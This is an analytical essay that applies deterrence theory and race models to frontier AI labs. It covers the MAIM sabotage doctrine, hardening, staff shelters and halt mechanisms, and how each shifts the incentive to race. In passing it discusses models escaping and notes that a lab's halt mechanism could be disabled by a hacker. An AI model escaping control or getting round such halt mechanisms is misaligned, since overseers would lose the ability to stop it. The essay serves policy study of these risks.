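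Verification also has risks. CSET warned that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. An inspector who knows enough to judge whether a breakthrough is close may also know enough to help a competitor copy it. The inspector in the example might also report that a breakthrough was near, which would raise the 56 percent estimate to about 92 percent and give a frightened government better grounds for acting on its fear.

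### Restraint from a lab that keeps scaling

A skeptic could say that none of this matters while labs keep scaling, which means training models with ever more computing power. Their contracts also suggest that scaling will continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's computing deals in the eleven months to August 2026 could be worth as much as $517 billion. A two-week pause seems negligible compared with deals of that size.

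Patell and Guest give this objection a theoretical basis, although they are writing about governments. An aggressive state that expects AI to give it overwhelming power has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its adversaries calm until it has that power, so it will accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would. Threats to its reputation don't help much either, because a state that had won such power might no longer care what others thought. A lab that hoped to win outright could reason the same way, and would gladly give up a few weeks of training to stop its rivals from hurrying.

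But a restrained lab can still spend much of its time scaling. In one strategy that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes, the leading lab races until its models are a certain distance ahead of safety research, then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. Racing forever can also be a stable outcome, so a lot depends on what each lab expects the others to do, and a believable signal could matter a great deal.

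Rivals would find it hard to recognize such a lab early on, because it behaves exactly like a reckless one until it reaches the point where it ought to wait. The lab could help them by publishing that point in advance and letting outsiders confirm when it gets there. It could also put money at risk. Patell and Guest discuss an escrow scheme in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. A lab could do something similar with a promise to limit training, though the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the prize for winning.

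The objection is therefore right about announcements, short pauses and promises that a lab can rewrite, but not about commitments that outsiders can check and the lab can't easily escape. Labs have made few such commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the accord's audits cover how much effort the companies put into safety, and that the accord has no penalties and no rule about how fast they may develop AI. A rival that reads those audits may learn how careful a lab is but still have to guess when, or whether, it would stop.

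## When protecting oneself threatens others: deterrence theory and AI sabotage

A rival might fear a lab's preparations even if it knew exactly what the lab intended, because protection lets the lab do things that would otherwise be too dangerous for it. Nuclear strategists worked on this problem in the late 1950s. Once each superpower could destroy the other's cities, each was safe mainly because the other would suffer terribly if it started a war. A government that found a way to protect its people would have less reason not to attack, and its opponent might think it was preparing to strike.

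### Striking out of fear

Two governments can have reason to attack each other even if both would prefer peace. One fears an attack and thinks about striking first. The other realizes this and thinks about striking sooner, which makes the original fear more reasonable. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asked whether fears could multiply like this between two rational players who understand their situation.

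In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, Schelling's colleague at RAND, described a government's "critical risk", the chance of being attacked above which striking first looks better than waiting. It equals the difference in value, to that government, between peace and striking first, divided by the difference between peace and being struck.

Suppose a government values peace at 1, striking first at 0.6 and being struck at 0. If it expects an attack with probability q, waiting is worth 1 − q on average, so it will strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 percent.

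If the government has a shelter that raises the value of being struck to 0.3 and changes nothing else, waiting is worth 1 − 0.7q. The shelter makes the government more willing to wait, and it will do so unless it puts the chance of an attack above about 57 percent.

But shelters might help a government even more in a war that it starts. The government could choose the date, move people to safety beforehand and destroy many enemy missiles on the ground, so the shelters would only have to withstand a weakened retaliation. If the shelters also raise the value of striking first to 0.85, the threshold falls to about 21 percent.

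| | Value of striking first | Value of being struck | Government strikes if it puts the chance of attack above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shelter | 0.6 | 0 | 40% |
| Shelter that helps only a victim | 0.6 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Shelter that also helps an attacker | 0.85 | 0.3 | 21% |

With these invented numbers, a shelter that adds 0.3 to the value of being struck makes its owner more dangerous if it adds more than 0.12 to the value of striking first. So a shelter could help its owner twice as much when struck as when striking first and still make war more likely.

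A shelter can also frighten the other government into striking first. Suppose both sides put the chance of attack at 30 percent and neither has a shelter, so both wait. If one side then builds the shelter that lowers its threshold to 21 percent, it will prefer to strike. If the other side works this out, it will expect an attack and try to strike first, even though both still prefer peace to every other outcome.

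Ellsberg used the same reasoning to criticize a plan to put American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have been slow to launch and easy to destroy, so they would hardly have discouraged a Soviet attack. But they would have done the Soviet Union great damage in an American attack, which gave Soviet leaders more reason to act on an ambiguous warning. Ellsberg preferred submarines and well-protected missiles, which could survive an attack and would add little to America's ability to start a war. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, likewise wanted forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

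Many strategists concluded that protecting weapons would reassure a rival but protecting cities would alarm it. Ellsberg was more cautious, and thought the effect of civil defense would depend on how it changed every part of the calculation about whether to attack.

### The security dilemma

A household can put bars on its windows without threatening its neighbors, but among states, Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), "one state's gain in security often inadvertently threatens others". Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. British leaders saw the growing German fleet as a threat, but often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

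Governments in this position may even forget that restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, but not if neither did.

The security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when observers can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. It is most dangerous when both are true, because a peaceful state then has to arm in the same way as an aggressive one. Under nuclear deterrence, the labels "defensive" and "offensive" are misleading, because a city shelter looks purely defensive but weakens the other side's ability to deter an attack.

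Protection can also make cooperation easier. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do instead of reacting to the first sign of danger. One of Jervis's examples is a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. Suppose they all wanted to stay if most of the others stayed, but feared being the last to leave. The guarantee would make waiting safer, so more of them would stay.

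A lab that pauses similarly fears that a rival will overtake it. If it could count on keeping access to the leader's technology, it could risk waiting. A bunker doesn't guarantee that access, though it might protect the lab's leaders from the disaster that could follow if everyone kept racing.

Jervis thought this was the wrong kind of protection because a state that would suffer little if cooperation broke down leaves others with "few hostages for its good behavior", and they may arm themselves in response. The leaders of an AI lab are hostages in this sense unless they have a refuge they trust.

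### When a lead in AI is a threat

The fear of surprise attack has no close equivalent if the danger is an accident that harms everyone alike, because a rival can't protect itself from a lab's runaway model by building its own dangerous model first.

The nuclear comparison fits better if the leader in AI could use its lead against everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the AI data company Scale AI), argues that powerful states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain dominance through superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would have reason to intervene whether it expected the rival to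 control the superintelligence or to lose control of it.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practicing MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike, and that nobody has to prove who carried out the sabotage.

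The threatened sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. A government might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that starting with milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* also lists paying criminals to cut a data center's cables and repeatedly assassinating leading AI researchers as possible steps.

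Even a limited step could lead to war. In *The strategy of conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper, where nobody knows exactly how likely they are to slip. A state that sabotaged a data center to show its resolve would expose both itself and its rival to this uncertain risk.

Delaney puts the chance of MAIM slowing AI by at least six months at about 25 percent. For the case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur, he multiplies a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that several things have to happen before sabotage slows AI.

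### What a foreign government would have to see

Hendrycks and his coauthors suggested that states treat fully automated AI research as a warning sign, because systems that design their successors could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. To detect it, a foreign government would watch chips, computing power, data centers and the work of a lab's scientists.

These signs may not reveal much. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had relied partly on better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images. The signs could also cause a false alarm if Washington saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and concluded that China was about to build superintelligence.

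A government that fears missing a breakthrough may act on weak evidence. AI Frontiers describes a spiral much like Schelling's, in which each country expects to be attacked by the other if it seems close to superintelligence, so it considers attacking first. Better spying might not calm the two countries, because spies, like inspectors, can also steal a project's secrets.

MIRI objects that automated research comes too late to serve as a warning. AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act, and by the time this is obvious a state may have very little time left. The proposal is also partly circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers,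 which are easier to monitor. That would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the US power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Everyone would also notice an attack on the grid, whereas automated research happens inside a company's own computers.

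The harder it is to observe research directly, the more tempting it is to rely on indirect signs such as a lab's visible preparations, much as the KGB did in Operation RYAN. A foreign analyst might take a sudden departure of senior researchers as evidence of a bid for dominance, even if the researchers left only because they were frightened.

### Would sabotage stop anything?

Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts that the threat behind MAIM is believable. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had warned earlier that such mutual threats could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

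Less violent sabotage might only delay a project. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

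A saboteur would also have to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more exposed than this suggests. The largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and security at most labs was "remarkably lax" when they wrote in September 2025. They add that a threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because the lab has to spend money defending itself. They also argue that many objections to MAIM are really objections to racing for superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM.

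That last reply is partly right, since states may well consider sabotage without encouragement from American policy writers. But a public doctrine could still make them expect sabotage sooner, and the spiral depends on what they expect of each other.

Newer work at RAND, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), supports the claim that the temptation to sabotage comes from the race itself. Root models the United States and China in a series of games. In the simplest, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but whatever one does, the other does better by sabotaging it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes worsens the outlook. The outlook improves when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, because avoiding them gives both a reason to cooperate.

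### Hardened data centers and protected staff

Hardening means making AI facilities more difficult to attack, for example with stronger cybersecurity, guards or underground buildings. Dispersal means spreading the work over many sites, so that losing one matters less. A foreign government could notice either, and the two sides in the MAIM debate disagree about what it should conclude from them.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They think a state that refused to negotiate or allow inspections, and hardened its projects anyway, would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. Supporters of MAIM also favor building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A remote data center could therefore signal that a country accepts mutual vulnerability,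 although a remote refuge for staff might suggest the opposite.

Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first official policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also take the Cold War as their model and want the US AI industry to be resilient enough to discourage attacks.

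The earlier arithmetic, applied to a foreign government deciding whether to sabotage a leading lab, shows how both views could be right at different times. The government values a world in which nobody seeks dominance at 1, and sabotage now at 0.6. If it waits and the lab succeeds, the outcome is worth 0 if the government can do nothing later, but 0.3 if it can still damage the project. While the lab remains vulnerable, the government will wait unless it thinks the chance of a bid for dominance is above 57 percent.

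If the lab starts moving its computers underground, sabotage still works today but won't next year, so the threshold drops to 40 percent. Once the move is complete, sabotage might be worth only 0.2, and the threshold rises to 80 percent. The most dangerous period is during construction, as Lewis Strauss feared with American fallout shelters in 1958. A lab that intends to harden its facilities would do better to start early, before anyone thinks it is close to superintelligence.

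*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Stronger defenses might therefore make an attack less likely but more violent if it happened.

Mazarr's comparison has another weakness. A hardened missile silo protects a country's ability to retaliate but doesn't by itself help it win, whereas a hardened data center could protect the project that rivals fear. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no one project would give a country total dominance. If he is right, hardening mostly protects a valuable industry, but if automated research can open a large lead within months, it protects a bid for dominance. The disagreement about hardening is therefore largely about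 how fast AI will progress.

The same problem affects dispersal. Schelling observed that the risk of surprise attack can reverse the usual conclusions about disarmament. A treaty that allowed each side only a few missiles might leave too few to retaliate after an attack, so a higher limit could be safer. MAIM, by contrast, works better with a few large, exposed data centers, because rivals can watch these sites and know they could disable them.

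Ordinary safety measures can be difficult to distinguish from hardening against sabotage. OpenAI cuts research models off from the internet to stop them from escaping, but this also hinders foreign spies and saboteurs, as does protection against thieves. Even purely domestic resilience may not look neutral, because countries that cope well with AI accidents could gain a competitive advantage, as Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

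Protecting staff threatens rivals less than protecting computers does, as long as a project can't continue without its data centers. A mountain refuge for staff would not keep a training run going. It could matter more to a government considering attacks on researchers, because survivors could rebuild the project elsewhere. A guarded site that housed both the researchers and their computers would be far more alarming than a refuge, because it would let the work survive.

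### Letting rivals see the stop button

A halt mechanism addresses one of the two fears behind MAIM. If a foreign government worries that an American lab will lose control of a model, it has less reason to sabotage the lab after seeing it stop a model promptly. But the government may also fear that the lab will keep control and that Washington will use the model to dominate everyone else. Better control could make that fear worse, because an obedient superintelligence would be a more useful weapon.

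The mechanism would reduce rivals' fear of domination only if they had a say in when it stops a project. Two governments could agree, for instance, that fully automated AI research must stop until both have inspected it, and let inspectors check that it has stopped. A government that trusted this arrangement would have less to lose by waiting, much as it would if it could still sabotage the project later, and it wouldn't have to launch missiles to get that protection.

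In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), Schelling argued that a country could improve its own military position by working with an enemy to prevent surprise attacks, without giving up its defenses. Similarly, a lab that let rivals check its halt mechanism could keep doing research while giving them less reason to attack it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing that countries halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI. If governments could verify that everyone was complying, most of the motive for sabotage would disappear. But governments would first have to accept the halt, including those that expected to win the AI race.

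Giving a rival the power to shut down one's AI research at will would be the strongest assurance, but the rival could use it just to catch up. No government is likely to give an adversary that power over its companies.

OpenAI may have created a limited version of this power by accident. Because model output stops whenever Control Room goes down, a foreign hacker who disabled it could interrupt OpenAI's frontier research without destroying anything. Supporters of MAIM might find that a useful alternative to bombing a data center. OpenAI has good reason to prevent such an attack, but doing so may become harder as it tells outsiders more about how the mechanism works.

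## How protection changes the incentive to race: models of risky competition

A shelter that makes defeat more bearable can make a government more willing to strike first. It might similarly make an AI lab more willing to rush, because the lab's leaders would have less to lose from a disaster they caused. Mathematical models of technology races help show when this would happen. They also show why a measure that protects everyone, such as a halt mechanism, can make labs more willing to rush too.

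### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI gets built.

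A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus the enmity between them, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Each team keeps cutting safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra chance that its own victory ends in disaster. The race gets more dangerous as enmity rises, and usually as more teams join. It is safer when skill affects who wins much more than cutting safety does.

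Knowing more can also make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities could be anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose total safety, so there is no disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 33 percent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's.

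A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. But when enmity is low and capability has little effect on who wins, teams that know each other's capabilities may be safer than teams that know only their own.

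In this model a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but shelters are easy to add. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Without shelters, both choose total safety. If each has a shelter that makes a disaster worth half as much to it as a success, each cuts its safety level to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent. Few real shelters could protect their owners that well, but weaker ones would still push the teams toward less safety.

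### What a rival learns from a pause

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. They found that states run less risk when they know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, unless the race is highly decisive. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners doesn't improve a state's odds much, and a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to gamble.

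One of their examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4 long-range missiles, compared with 40 of their own. They chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model, but it does show that exaggerating a lead can backfire.

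OpenAI's August slowdown gave its rivals this kind of information by hinting at how capable Astra was. If the AI race is decisive, that news could make a lab close behind less careful. If luck still matters a lot, it might discourage a lab far behind from gambling.

In these models, each competitor chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, labs can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Secrecy is the bigger danger in that setting, because a lab that has promised to go slowly can race in private and build a lasting lead before its rivals see the new AI model and respond. A longer delay between building a model and releasing it makes it harder for labs to trust one another to hold back.

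The two results are compatible. In a one-time choice, a lab can use information only to work out how much it would gain by cutting corners, but in a continuing race labs can also use it to catch cheats. A pause is therefore more likely to reassure rivals if an outside evaluator can keep monitoring the lab afterwards. A bunker doesn't help with either problem, because it doesn't show how capable a lab's models are or how fast the lab is working.

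### When better safety raises the total risk

Making a technology safer can lead to more disasters if people use it sooner as a result. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a new technology over time. At each stage, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

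In one of their calculations, enmity is fairly low and one state starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, both states use it at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. Engineers who cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make the race more dangerous. Below 16 percent, reducing the risk further would make the race safer, because both states would already be using that version.

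The same reasoning implies that safety improvements are more likely to help bitter rivals, because they would take the risk anyway. Among more cautious competitors, a safety improvement has to be larger to help.

Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation and distinguish it from moral hazard. Risk compensation happens when people do more of something because it has become less likely to cause harm, as racing drivers did when their cars became safer. A halt mechanism can lead to risk compensation, while an insider shelter can lead to moral hazard because it protects the people who choose the risk and leaves everyone else exposed.

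In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, making disasters less likely can likewise make joint restraint unsustainable. Labs are safe as long as their AI models don't get ahead of safety research, but beyond that point a disaster can strike at any moment. With the growth rates from one of the paper's illustrations and a constant disaster rate, labs can't sustain joint restraint if the disaster rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or hold back, depending on what they expect of each other. A halt mechanism that cut the rate from 0.6 to 0.3 would therefore leave racing as the only outcome.

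Faster safety research has the opposite effect in the same model. It lets labs move more quickly without leaving the safe zone, so they gain less by racing ahead. A lab that wants to encourage restraint might therefore do more good by sharing safety research than by announcing that it can stop a dangerous model quickly.

### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how a shelter and a halt mechanism differ. Two labs can each be careful or fast. If both are careful, there is no risk of catastrophe and each expects a payoff of 50. If only one goes fast, its payoff is 80, but there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which it loses L. If L is 400, its expected payoff from going fast is 40, which is less than 50, so both labs stay careful.

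An insider shelter that halves the lab's own loss to 200 raises the value of going fast to 60, and so does a halt mechanism that halves the chance of catastrophe to 5 percent. Either measure is enough to make a lab abandon caution.

The outcome depends on how much a lab loses by falling behind. Suppose that, before accounting for risk, a careful lab with a fast rival expects 20 and two fast labs expect 50 each. Going fast then gains a lab 30 whatever its rival does, and each fast lab adds its own share to the total risk. If both labs have the same protection, both go fast.

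| | Lab's own loss | Risk added by each fast lab | Value of going fast alone | What both labs do | Risk to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 400 | 10 points | 40 | Careful | 0% |
| Insider shelters | 200 | 10 points | 60 | Fast | 20% |
| Halt mechanisms | 400 | 5 points | 60 | Fast | 10% |
| No protection, higher stakes | 1,000 | 10 points | −20 | Careful | 0% |
| Shelters, higher stakes | 500 | 10 points | 30 | Careful | 0% |
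| Halt mechanisms, higher stakes | 1,000 | 5 points | 30 | Careful | 0% |

To a lab's leaders, a shelter that halves their loss from a catastrophe is worth as much as a halt mechanism that halves the chance of one. But everyone else faces twice as much risk when the labs have shelters as when they have halt mechanisms. The fast race also leaves the labs worse off, since each expects a payoff of 10 after subtracting the risk, compared with 50 if both had stayed careful.

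When L is 1,000, no one is tempted to race under either measure, because even half of such a loss is too much to risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar idea to argue that countries might choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest, if losing control of it would harm them more than winning would benefit them. The people who fear AI most are also the most likely to want a shelter, so shelter owners may be the people least tempted to race by having one.

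### If only one lab has a shelter

If L is 400 and only the first lab has a shelter, that lab goes fast. The second lab expects −20 if it stays careful and −30 if it also goes fast, so it stays careful, even though the first lab's shelter has lowered its expected payoff by 70.

The result changes if a lab loses more by falling behind. Suppose a careful lab with a fast rival expects a payoff of only 5 before subtracting the risk. The second lab then gets −35 by staying careful and −30 by going fast, so it goes fast, and the first lab's shelter has destabilized the race.

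The second lab may even go fast before its rival does. With these numbers, it will go fast if it thinks the first lab is more than two-thirds likely to. A useless bunker could lead the second lab to go fast if it believed its rival trusted the bunker.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a model where states differ in how bad a disaster would be for them. They expected democracies to mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy chose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it was responding to its rival cutting corners. A careful lab that faces a sheltered competitor would be in a similar position.

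### When careful labs carry risk too

The calculations so far assume that a careful lab adds no risk, but a careful lab can also lose control of a model. Leaving out that risk makes a halt mechanism look worse than it should. Suppose each careful lab adds 6 percentage points of risk, each fast lab adds 10, and L is 1,000. Going fast still gains a lab 30, but the extra 4 points of risk raise its expected loss by 40, so both labs are careful and the total risk is 12 percent.

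A halt mechanism now reduces the risk from careful labs as well as fast ones. Its benefit depends on how well it works.

| Share of catastrophes the mechanism prevents | What both labs do | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Careful | 12% |
| 20% | Careful | 9.6% |
| 30% | Fast | 14% |
| 50% | Fast | 10% |

A mechanism that prevents half of all catastrophes leads both labs to go fast but still leaves the public safer. One that prevents 30 percent is worse than none, because it also leads the labs to go fast but prevents too few catastrophes to offset the added risk. Shelters that halved the labs' own losses would also make both labs go fast, raising the total risk to 20 percent.

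The labs' beliefs about their halt mechanisms matter as much as the mechanisms themselves. If labs think the mechanisms prevent half of all catastrophes when the true share is 20 percent, they will go fast and the total risk will be 16 percent. OpenAI's slow shutdown in September suggests that a lab can easily make this mistake. An outside test of the mechanism would help correct the mistake, and so would a rule that kept labs careful even after their systems improved. With such a rule, a mechanism that prevents half of all catastrophes would cut the total risk from 12 to 6 percent.

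### Would a shelter really make a lab bolder?

A shelter may protect its owners from too few disasters to change their behavior. In the first example, it has to cut the lab's loss by more than a quarter, from 400 to below 300, before going fast becomes the better choice. A bunker that worked in one catastrophe out of ten would reduce the loss by much less than that. It might help in a pandemic or a long power failure, but it would be nearly useless against a hostile superintelligence. Even leaders who survived would lose their company, most of their wealth and many people they love. This objection is strong, but it fails if the leaders overrate their bunker or were already close to going fast.

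Another objection is that the people who prepare rarely set a lab's pace. The Anthropic employees who reportedly looked at remote land could not order a training run on their own. But employees can slow a lab by resigning, refusing work or signing letters such as "Pacing the Frontier". A refuge might make some of them comfortable enough to stay and keep quiet, or give others the security to quit, and it's hard to know which effect would be stronger. A bunker for a whole research team, like the one Ilya Sutskever promised, is more worrying because it would protect the lab's leaders too.

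A lab may also think that its own choice makes no difference to the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) considers two competitors who each expect the other to launch a powerful AI if they don't, with the same chance of catastrophe either way. Each would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it, so only the prize affects the decision, not the size of the catastrophe. A shelter wouldn't affect the decision either, because it would be worth just as much if the rival caused the disaster. This model fits a race that ends with a single decisive launch better than one in which every careless lab adds its own chance of an accident, as in the worked example.

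Tan also shows how fear of catastrophe can make a lab hurry. Suppose a lab would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and thinks its own AI is 10 percentage points less likely to cause one than its rival's. It then has an extra incentive of 100 to launch first. If a shelter halved its loss, that incentive would fall to 50. A shelter could therefore slightly weaken the incentive to race for a lab that races because it distrusts everyone else.

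The most serious objection is that competition matters so much that private protection hardly counts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with 338 people who played rival companies in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, move one and a half steps and earn more money. Whoever got further won a prize, but a winner who had taken risks could have a setback and lose everything. As in the earlier race model *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk fell only on the player who took it, so lowering it resembles giving that player a shelter.

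Players for whom the chance of a setback could reach 60 percent took risks about as often as those for whom it could reach 90 percent. A group with a maximum of 10 percent seemed to take more risks, although the difference was not statistically significant after the first round. A shelter that removed only part of the danger might therefore change little, while one that removed nearly all of it might matter more. Players were also more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The findings about opponents came from an unplanned analysis. The players stood to lose only their winnings in a game.

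Economic models also suggest that competition can outweigh fear. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a certain market size, firms race toward AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pull of winning from the harm a racing lab can ignore because it falls on others. A shelter adds only to that second factor, so it will hardly affect the lab's pace if the pull of winning is much stronger.

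*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that many AI firms worry more about falling behind than about a rare but enormous legal bill. It proposes requiring them to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would insist on minimum safety measures. Many of the harms fall on people outside the companies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, so the companies have too little reason to prevent them. Liability increases the share of the loss that a lab bears, while a shelter reduces it. In the first example, a sheltered lab would become careful again if a catastrophe also cost it more than 100 in damages.

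No one can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the courts, though. Tan argues that the threat of lawsuits would still deter labs, since they can't know how bad a disaster would be. That is plausible for a lab that mostly fears smaller disasters, but a lab that expects either success or extinction has little reason to worry about being sued. Insurance is more promising for the second kind of lab because the insurer can demand safeguards before the lab starts.

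If commercial pressure outweighs everything else, shelters are mostly harmless and halt mechanisms are more useful than the first example suggests. When L is only 200, both labs go fast even without protection, and the public faces a 20 percent risk. A shelter wouldn't change that, but a halt mechanism that prevented half of all catastrophes would cut the risk to 10 percent, because the labs are already going as fast as they can.
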